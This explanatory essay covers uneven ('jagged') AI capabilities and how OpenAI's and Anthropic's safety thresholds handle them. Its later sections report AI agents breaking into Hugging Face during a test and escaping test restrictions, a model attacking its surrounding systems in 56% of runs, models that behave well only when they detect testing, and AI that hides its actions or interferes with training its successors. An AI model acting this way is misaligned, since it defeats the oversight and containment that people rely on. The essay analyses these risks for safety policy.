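Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, treats the difficulty as a lack of information. A company can publish its model's average accuracy, but a user needs to know how reliable the model is on the task at hand.

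Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the system knows how to do, and the planks between them sag more when the pylons are further apart. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

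0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can accept an average of up to 6 metres would trust the bridge given the first figure but should stay off it given the second.

The full model replaces the bridge with a line of tasks. Known tasks lie along it at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. The correct answer changes unpredictably from each task to the next, and the AI makes the best possible guess from the known tasks on either side. If these are at distances a and b, the expected squared error is

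σ² = (a × b) / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known task and highest in the middle of a gap. Across a gap of length X, it averages X/6. The average gap is 1/λ long, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it averages 2/λ. A user therefore meets an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the average error in a gap of length 1/λ.

Gans assumes that using the AI on a task is worth 1 − σ²/q, where q is high if mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and that not using it is worth zero. A user who can't see the gaps should then use the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

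Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge becomes safer everywhere, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long spans, and the span the walker is on at any moment is on average 36% longer than the simple average. Likewise, a larger model can make fewer mistakes and still surprise its users just as much by where it makes them.

Letting users see the spans can make a bridge useful without adding pylons. For the walker with a 6-metre limit, each metre of a span of length X is worth 1 − X/6, which is about 0.67 on the short spans and −0.33 on the long ones. Averaged over the whole bridge, crossing every span is worth −0.13 per metre, while crossing only the short ones is worth +0.13. An AI system that reliably warned users when it was unsure would have the same effect.

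Users can also learn from experience where the AI fails, but Gans calculates that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways and reliability changes abruptly between them. A user who gives up on the AI after a bad mistake stops learning where it works.

The inspection paradox applies only if a test gives short and long gaps equal weight. A test that drew its tasks at random from the user's own work would give the right figure of 6.8 metres. Few public benchmarks do this. Programming makes up a far larger share of agent benchmarks than of the economy, and it is one of the best-covered parts of the bridge. Even from a perfectly representative average, a user couldn't tell whether the next task lies near a pylon.

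### Where the gaps come from

Gans takes the gaps as given. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to explain them by the way training divides its effort. Every training step changes the model's parameters in a direction that lowers its error on the training objective. Some abilities improve a lot when the parameters move that way, and others hardly at all. If G₁ to G_m are the total gains in m abilities and Ḡ is their average, Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance

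J = ((G₁ − Ḡ)² + … + (G_m − Ḡ)²) / m

Suppose three abilities gain 8, 1 and 1 points, which makes J about 10.9. If the developer trains for twice as long and divides the effort in the same way, the gains are 16, 2 and 2, and J rises to 43.6. The gaps between the gains have doubled along with the gains themselves. On this theory, more computing power won't make a model's abilities more even unless the developer also changes what it trains for, for instance by rewarding long-term planning. An ability that shares machinery with a favoured one will improve even without such a change, as in the calculation of transfer between training tasks.

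Shu and Wei present a theorem that uneven effort must produce uneven gains, but the proof has a gap. Their measure of effort divides each training step entirely among the listed abilities, even if most of the step affects none of them. One ability can therefore be assigned twice as much effort as another and gain the same amount. They report no experiments. Their prediction that uneven effort early in training will lead to uneven abilities later is worth testing, which a developer could do by measuring both during a training run.

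A simpler explanation is that models learn what people have recorded. The Indian Express points out that the internet contains a lot about what people do on computers and comparatively little about the physical world. The car question may be an example, because people often write that one should walk short distances but rarely write that a car has to be at the garage before a mechanic can repair it. Reinforcement learning adds to the imbalance because it works best where a program can check the answer. Karpathy wrote in 2025 that models "spike" in ability near such tasks.

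Missing memory produces a different kind of gap, because more training data about bookkeeping wouldn't help a model remember on Friday what a client told it on Monday. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) lists limited memory and gaps in reliability among the constraints on current models.

Some apparent gaps in ability are differences in how much harm a mistake does. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares AI tools that write research reports with agents that shop online. He finds the report tools more useful, partly because a flawed report does less damage than a wrong purchase. Even if both were right nine times in ten, people would probably keep using only the report tools.

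### Whether the unevenness will last

In an October 2025 talk, published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that AI may keep improving and also keep failing in important ways. One of her examples was a small shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run in the company's office. She was impressed that Claude set prices and sold goods. But it also didn't accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost.

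Toner gives four reasons why gaps may last:

- Some results are hard to check. A program can mark a proof, but a business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong.
- Some knowledge is hard to give to a model. Programmers can paste in their code. A colleague of hers who manages research grants has to know which official guidance is out of date and whom to call for an exception.
- Some work has opponents. Nobody is trying to sabotage a scientist's AI assistant, but an army's enemies have every reason to attack its systems.
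- Some work is physical, including parts of jobs that look purely mental. An event planner can do most things online but still needs to walk through the venue.

Toner thinks AI may eventually overcome these barriers and surpass people at most or all tasks, and that the order in which it does so will affect who gains power and who loses work. People who can fill in for AI's weaknesses may stay valuable for a long time. She also concludes that anyone who wants AI to help defend against cyberattacks or pandemics should work on those uses now, because they may not improve by themselves.

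*The shape of AGI*, a Windows on Theory blog post written when GPT-4 was new, expects AI abilities to remain uneven even after AGI is reached. GPT-4 did better than the median student on many advanced school exams but lost at noughts and crosses without noticing. The post expects a system with "50% human performance" to have some skills above human level and others far below it. It also expects progress to be gradual, because abilities seem to grow with the logarithm of computing power. GPT-4 took an estimated 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, yet their abilities still overlapped a great deal.

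A reader replied that this leaves out how skills reinforce one another. In 2021, researchers estimated that without better algorithms, a language model would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Two years later, GPT-4 scored 73% by reasoning in steps, checking its work and running code. The author agreed that such inventions speed up progress, but didn't think they necessarily change the shape of the overall capability curve. This doesn't settle how they affect the gaps between skills. A tool that helps with only one kind of problem may widen the gaps, but step-by-step reasoning helps with many kinds, so it could close several at once.

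Toner describes two common arguments that the gaps will close. One is that companies will soon be able to buy a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that does everything a human colleague can do through a computer. The other is that once AI can do AI research, it will find ways to fix its own weaknesses. She also mentions a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that places GPT-2 level with a preschooler, GPT-3 with a primary school pupil and GPT-4 with a clever high school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. A single line cannot show uneven abilities, such as those of a system that passes exams but loses at noughts and crosses.

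Some gaps have closed very quickly. In April 2026 The Indian Express cited ARC-AGI-3 as a test that average people could solve and the leading AI systems could not. By September GPT-6 Astra was finishing most of its levels in fewer moves than the median player. In November Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, was much better at controlling robots, even on tasks "it has never explicitly been trained to do". The announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also said that the model beat most specialised robot controllers on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. If this holds up, it is evidence of transfer into the physical work that Toner expected to lag. But this is a company's claim about its own product, and a model that was never trained on a particular task may still have been trained on robots. Toner's example of physical skill was also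 harder to simulate. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments and has to work out why they don't quite fit.

Better models may be less consistent in some respects. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models 155 open questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Each model kept proposing ideas until it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Stronger models had more ideas on average, but the number also varied more between questions, from a handful to a great many. This is partly because the count can't go below zero and has no upper limit, so a model with a higher average has more room to vary. The models tested were also from 2025 or earlier.

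Mathur and colleagues found that teams of different models produced more ideas than any single model. The models had different strengths. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in the physics of solids and liquids and weaker in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience. Combining models with different gaps can therefore cover some of those gaps before any one model improves, but it can't help with a weakness they all share, such as the lack of lasting memory.

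### One user's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, used Fable 5.2 before its release and described the results on his blog, One Useful Thing, in November 2026. His test was informal and had no control group, and he chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself. It is much weaker evidence than the consultants' experiment, but it gives a picture of where a leading model's gaps are now.

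Mollick defines AGI for this purpose as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". In his view, its unevenness no longer shows up mainly as simple errors or invented facts.

| Task | What the model did well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small keyboard with lights into a games console | Worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games at the first attempt | Nothing that Mollick reports |
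| Launch a business that earns $20,000 a year | Screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to build a service for equipment sellers | Mollick stopped before it could trade, because he doubted it would deliver what customers paid for |
| Recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | Built a site covering 35 major works, in which he found no major errors | The first version was joyless and the second was childish |
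| Do original research on new companies | Found data on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company | The paper ran to 182 pages, and the model had not registered its plans in advance as he had asked |

In the research project, the model estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick considers the design better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the model added another analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything, and no human has fully checked the results.

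The mistakes were easy to fix once he pointed them out. The model redesigned the Auden site within minutes, but it hadn't identified the first version as dull. A user with less taste or less knowledge of poetry might have published it. The consultants faced a similar problem in 2023, when they had to notice that a well-argued recommendation named the wrong brand. Models now produce far more ambitious work, and checking a 182-page paper takes much longer than reading a page of advice.

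In June, Mollick had found that an earlier model, Fable 5, improved "across the board on every task" (*What it feels like to work with Mythos*). Shu and Wei's calculation shows that improvement on every task can still leave the gaps between tasks as large as before. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds the new trial convincing if Mollick is honest, which he thinks is a fair assumption, but says he can't afford to use the model long enough to check. He also quotes Mollick wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long this phase will last.

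People can draw opposite conclusions from the same trial. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people judge AI by its best work and others by its worst, and that this tends to go with their general opinion of AI. Someone looking for new ideas can reasonably focus on the best results, since a bad idea is easy to discard, but anyone who wants to leave a model to run a business has to look at the worst.

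### When the weaker ability catches up

Uneven abilities also make it hard to say what a forecast of "human-level AI" means. Suppose a system has one ability at human level and another at a quarter of human level, and both double every year. After two years, the weaker ability reaches human level and the stronger one is at four times human level.

The system arguably reaches "human level overall" before that, depending on how one combines the two abilities:

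| Meaning of "human level overall" | When the system gets there | Stronger ability | Weaker ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary average is at human level | After about 8 months | 1.6 times human level | 0.4 times |
| The geometric mean is at human level | After 1 year | 2 times | 0.5 times |
| Both abilities are at human level | After 2 years | 4 times | 1 times |

Under every definition of artificial general intelligence, a system that qualifies is already superhuman at something. For it to only equal people at everything, all its abilities would have to reach human level at the same moment, which would be a strange coincidence.

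Faster progress alone doesn't change this. If both abilities double every six months, the weaker one catches up after one year instead of two, and the stronger one is still at four times human level. What matters is how fast they grow relative to each other. If the weaker ability starts at 1/k of human level and doubles every d_w years, while the stronger one starts at human level and doubles every d_s years, then at the moment of catching up the stronger ability is at

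k^(d_w / d_s)

times human level. A developer who concentrates on the weakness and makes it double every six months, while the other ability still doubles every year, gets a system that is only twice as good as people at its stronger task (4^½). If the weakness is something like memory, where extra data doesn't help much, and it doubles only every two years, the figure is 16 (4²).

The calculation needs a scale on which "four times human level" means something, such as the length of task a system can complete or the amount of work it does per hour. Exam marks don't work because nobody can score 400%, and nobody can be four times better at noughts and crosses than a person who never loses. Real abilities also don't double on schedule. But a forecast of when AI will match people at everything gives the date for its slowest ability, and a faster one can have useful or dangerous effects years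 earlier.

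## Safety rules tied to single capabilities or to generality

The largest AI developers allow for this uneven growth in their safety rules by setting separate limits for separate capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle behind the company's original 2023 policy as "if-then": if a model reaches a certain level of a named capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, the company introduces stricter safeguards. This level, called a capability threshold, applies whether or not anyone considers the model an AGI.

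### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from the belief that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if its risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to the harm.
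- Measurable: tests can follow the capability closely.
- Severe: the harm would reach the scale above.
- New: people could not have caused it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI put three capabilities on the list and gave each two thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
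|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses laboratory equipment to make a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
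| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by cutting the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, all three categories require better security. Biology and cybersecurity also require safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also work during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, the framework calls for a halt to further development. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and top management can accept or reject the advice.

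The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework's thresholds because only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. An AI that automates much of OpenAI's research would seem to need those safeguards at least as much. The framework partly addresses this in a separate list of "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet track. It suggests requiring a report on misalignment for any model that can carry out long plans without human direction and is rated High in any category.

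### What Astra's Critical rating triggered

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra was the first model to receive it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it attacked a well-defended browser through a web page and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary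 user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

OpenAI began adding safeguards before the rating was final. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automatic monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, stricter isolation from the internet, and a pause on many training and testing jobs until they met the new requirements. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. When OpenAI released Astra, it limited the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Because Astra doesn't refuse every such request, OpenAI adds other safeguards, such as programs that scan conversations for signs of abuse.

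In August, OpenAI let work on Astra continue where jobs met the new security requirements. This satisfied the rule about halting development only if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI was the judge of that. The rating still had practical effects that a declaration of AGI would not have had. No safety rule depended on whether Greg Brockman was right when he spoke of "the AGI era" two days later.

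### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic then uses classifiers to block dangerous answers, controls who is exempt from the classifiers, and secures the model against theft. The second threshold concerns new weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic would then extend the same protections to more kinds of requests and advise governments on how to detect such weapons early.

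Another threshold covers automated research, though Anthropic tests only AI research for now. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in one year, a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, a year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to log all critical AI development work, carry out ambitious security projects, systematically test how the models behave, and get outside review of its risk reports.

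The last threshold covers a combination of traits rather than a single skill. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately able to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Such a system might, for instance, interfere with the training of its successors. Anthropic has to report on the system's abilities and behaviour and on how well the company monitors them.

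These "if-then" triggers are weaker than their name suggests. Anthropic separates the measures it will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

OpenAI and Anthropic build similar models but track different risks, so at least one of their lists is probably incomplete. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is for cyberattacks, the category in which OpenAI gave its first Critical rating. OpenAI has no tracked category like Anthropic's combination of reliance, access and autonomy.

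### Why the rules don't wait for AGI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that "AGI" is too vague for policy and concentrate on three high-stakes capabilities: expert virology, advanced cyberattacks and AI research. A government trying to stop a terrorist group from making a virus needs to know whether an AI system can guide someone through the laboratory work, whatever else the system can do. Hendrycks later led the group that defined AGI more precisely, by ten abilities, but a total score would not help this government either, because a system that scores 57 out of 100 might be an excellent virologist.

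At a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that the idea of AI reaching human level had become "meaningless", because the systems would be very weak in some ways and "dangerous in the wrong hands" (reported by Das in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*). A rule that applied only to AGI would not take effect until the slowest ability to develop had reached human level, but a system without lasting memory may already be able to find a flaw in a hospital's software.

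The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a clear goal because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion, and which affected the war at once. They expect no particular level of ability to separate AGI from earlier systems. Its effects would depend on businesses and governments adopting it, which they expect to take decades. In their view, if a company declared that it had built AGI, nobody would know what to do differently.

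They also distinguish capability from power. A model may be able to write a fraudulent payment order, but it can't move money unless someone connects it to a bank account. People therefore keep much of their control by deciding what a system may access. This is a reason not to treat AGI as the moment when control ends, and it suggests that a list of capabilities is an incomplete guide to danger.

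Cybersecurity is the hardest case for the distinction between capability and power, because a model that can break into computers may use that capability to gain access nobody gave it. The distinction is still useful for most other skills, and it explains why both companies put so much effort into isolating their models.

### Aguirre's triple combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at its one task but neither general nor autonomous. The first ChatGPT was general and fairly intelligent but not autonomous, since it responded only when prompted. Aguirre considers systems with one or two of these properties useful and manageable. He thinks a system with high levels of all three could replace people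 instead of assisting them, and that people might not be able to take back control.

He would make the rules stricter as a system gains more of the three properties, with the heaviest legal liability for systems that combine all three. To keep the most dangerous systems from being built, he proposes capping computing power at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it.

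The proposal covers combinations directly, so regulators would not need to foresee each harm. It also allows specialised tools, which Aguirre wants developers to build instead. But autonomy and generality vary by degree, so regulators would need a way to measure each. Computing power is easier to measure, but a fixed limit on it becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, then after three years a developer at the limit could do what would once have taken 27 times as much computing.

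A program that broke into well-defended computers without supervision, and did nothing else, would be intelligent and autonomous but not general. Aguirre's proposal would therefore place it under lighter rules than a capable office assistant that works alone, though the program could be rated Critical under OpenAI's framework. Aguirre could cover such programs through separate laws on weapons, but he would then still need a list of dangerous capabilities.

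### If generality arrives all at once

Some people who worry about AGI think capability thresholds fail for a deeper reason, which is that general intelligence is close to all-or-nothing. A simple calculator can do only the operations its makers built in, but a machine with enough memory and the ability to choose its next step based on earlier results can in principle run any program. On this view, a mind might similarly change, over a fairly short period, from a collection of skills into something that can work out whatever it needs.

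Tests on the earlier system would then provide little evidence about the later one. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares called a version of this the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expects a system's abilities to extend to new situations much further than the good behaviour its developers trained into it. His main example is human evolution, which selected people for having descendants. Once people were intelligent enough, they invented contraception, which let them pursue what they enjoyed without having children.

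OpenAI, by contrast, expects AGI to come gradually and, as The Decoder reports, develops safety measures through experience with current systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, considers the assumption of gradual progress far too strong. He thinks AI has already changed abruptly several times, and that many current trends in how AI behaves would reverse, perhaps suddenly, once it became capable enough.

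The evidence so far doesn't suggest that AI becomes general all at once. Skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer between some fields but not others, and even Claude Fable 5.2 had obvious gaps in its abilities. Someone who expects a sudden change can answer that it hasn't happened yet, so their view is hard to test before it is too late for the result to be useful.

But safety evidence can fail without a sudden jump in intelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during tests. In one of OpenAI's trials, Sol tried to attack the surrounding computer systems in 56% of runs instead of solving its assigned task, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's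 better behaviour to improvements in training, but the score alone can't rule out that Astra was better at recognising the test. The claim that safety evidence can fail this way is weaker than Soares's but more convincing, because it requires only gradual progress.

### Combinations of capabilities

Thresholds for single capabilities can also miss dangers that need several skills together. Suppose an attack has five steps, each needing a different skill, and a model succeeds at four of them nine times in ten. If it succeeds at the fifth only one time in twenty, the attack works about 3% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.05). If the fifth skill improves to nine in ten, it works about 59% of the time. That skill might be as ordinary as persuading a receptionist to reset a password, which wouldn't cross any threshold.

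Testing every combination is impractical because OpenAI's three tracked and five research categories already form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. The framework singles out one pair, hacking ability and long-range autonomy. A model with both might get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also mentions models at other laboratories that escaped the restrictions on their tests.

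OpenAI had foreseen and listed the skill involved in the incident, but the agents used it where OpenAI's protections were weaker. At the High level, the framework requires the main safeguards against misuse and misalignment before release or large-scale internal use, but these agents were taking a test. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools. The company says its safeguards for released products would have prevented the attack.

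The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the importance of access, and Aguirre on autonomy. It is weaker evidence that generality was to blame, since a specialised hacking agent with the same freedom might have done the same. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond the current framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges the protections against the model's capabilities and access together, much as Anthropic does under its fourth threshold.

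### Skills nobody listed

The five criteria keep OpenAI's list short, but they also exclude some risks by design. A danger can't become a tracked category if nobody can measure it, however serious it might be, or if the harm builds up slowly and people could in theory repair it. The first version of the framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version doesn't, even though models have not become less persuasive since then.

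A harder problem is that developers don't choose most of the abilities their models acquire. Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains that developers train a large model to predict text and then bring out whatever abilities this produced. He therefore proposes a shared limit based on how well the model predicts. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text, then

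L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

is its loss, and e^L is its perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The perplexities in this table assume that OpenAI's published losses use natural logarithms.

| Loss on OpenAI's main test text | Perplexity | What appeared at about this level |
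|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected next) | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted from the models' losses which abilities would appear. He admits that OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will come next and may not be testing for them. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman widened this proposal into a call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control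 Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

This would be a threshold for general ability that needs no definition of AGI. It would apply even if the next dangerous skill were one nobody had thought of. But Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies use different test texts, so their losses are hard to compare. No one knows the lowest possible loss, and a tiny improvement close to it might mean a large gain in ability. Reasoning before answering makes models far more capable without changing the loss.

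Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks. Loss covers only the first stage of training and doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of their skill at programming and science, so a developer could stop just above the limit and then spend heavily on training the model to hack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also welcomes loss as one measure among several. He quotes a researcher at METR who prefers it to computing power as the basis for a limit, because more efficient algorithms lower loss without extra computing.

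A general limit can help a developer decide when to take precautions, but not which ones to take. For example, blocking requests about viruses does not stop an agent from leaving its test environment. The capability list is better for choosing safeguards, and developers might use the loss to tell when the list is likely to be out of date.

### Bounded systems or one general system

The disagreement over thresholds leads to different kinds of alignment work. If developers build systems with limited jobs, like Drexler's services or the modules that El-Mhamdi and colleagues want to specify, they can verify them one at a time. Suppose a system that only sorts insurance claims breaks no rules in 300 tests drawn at random from its real work. If its true violation rate were 1%, the chance of a clean record would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below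 1%. That limit might be good enough for claims that a person checks later, but it would be far too high for a system that handles 100,000 unsupervised tasks a day, because it would allow up to 1,000 violations daily.

The calculation works only if the tests resemble the later work. Nobody can draw a random sample from everything people will ask a general system to do next year, so its developer has to hope that good behaviour transfers to new situations, as skills must. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that these values should help models in unfamiliar situations, and that current models don't yet fully reflect them. Testers have to find out whether a model has learned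 the value or only the examples, which is much harder than checking a claims form.

Developers can combine the two approaches by limiting what a general model may do in each job. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports this, as does Aguirre's if the model has little autonomy. OpenAI already does something similar during research. It says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolating its models and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. This gives developers a definite boundary to test, but they have to retest it whenever a new model is better at breaking into computers.

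If Soares is right, neither approach is enough. Before the first fully general system existed, developers would need an alignment method they had good reason to trust, because experience with earlier systems would not carry over. Few researchers claim to have such a method. People who share Soares's view therefore tend to want a halt to development of the most general systems, and they would not accept a good safety record with today's models as a reason to lift it.
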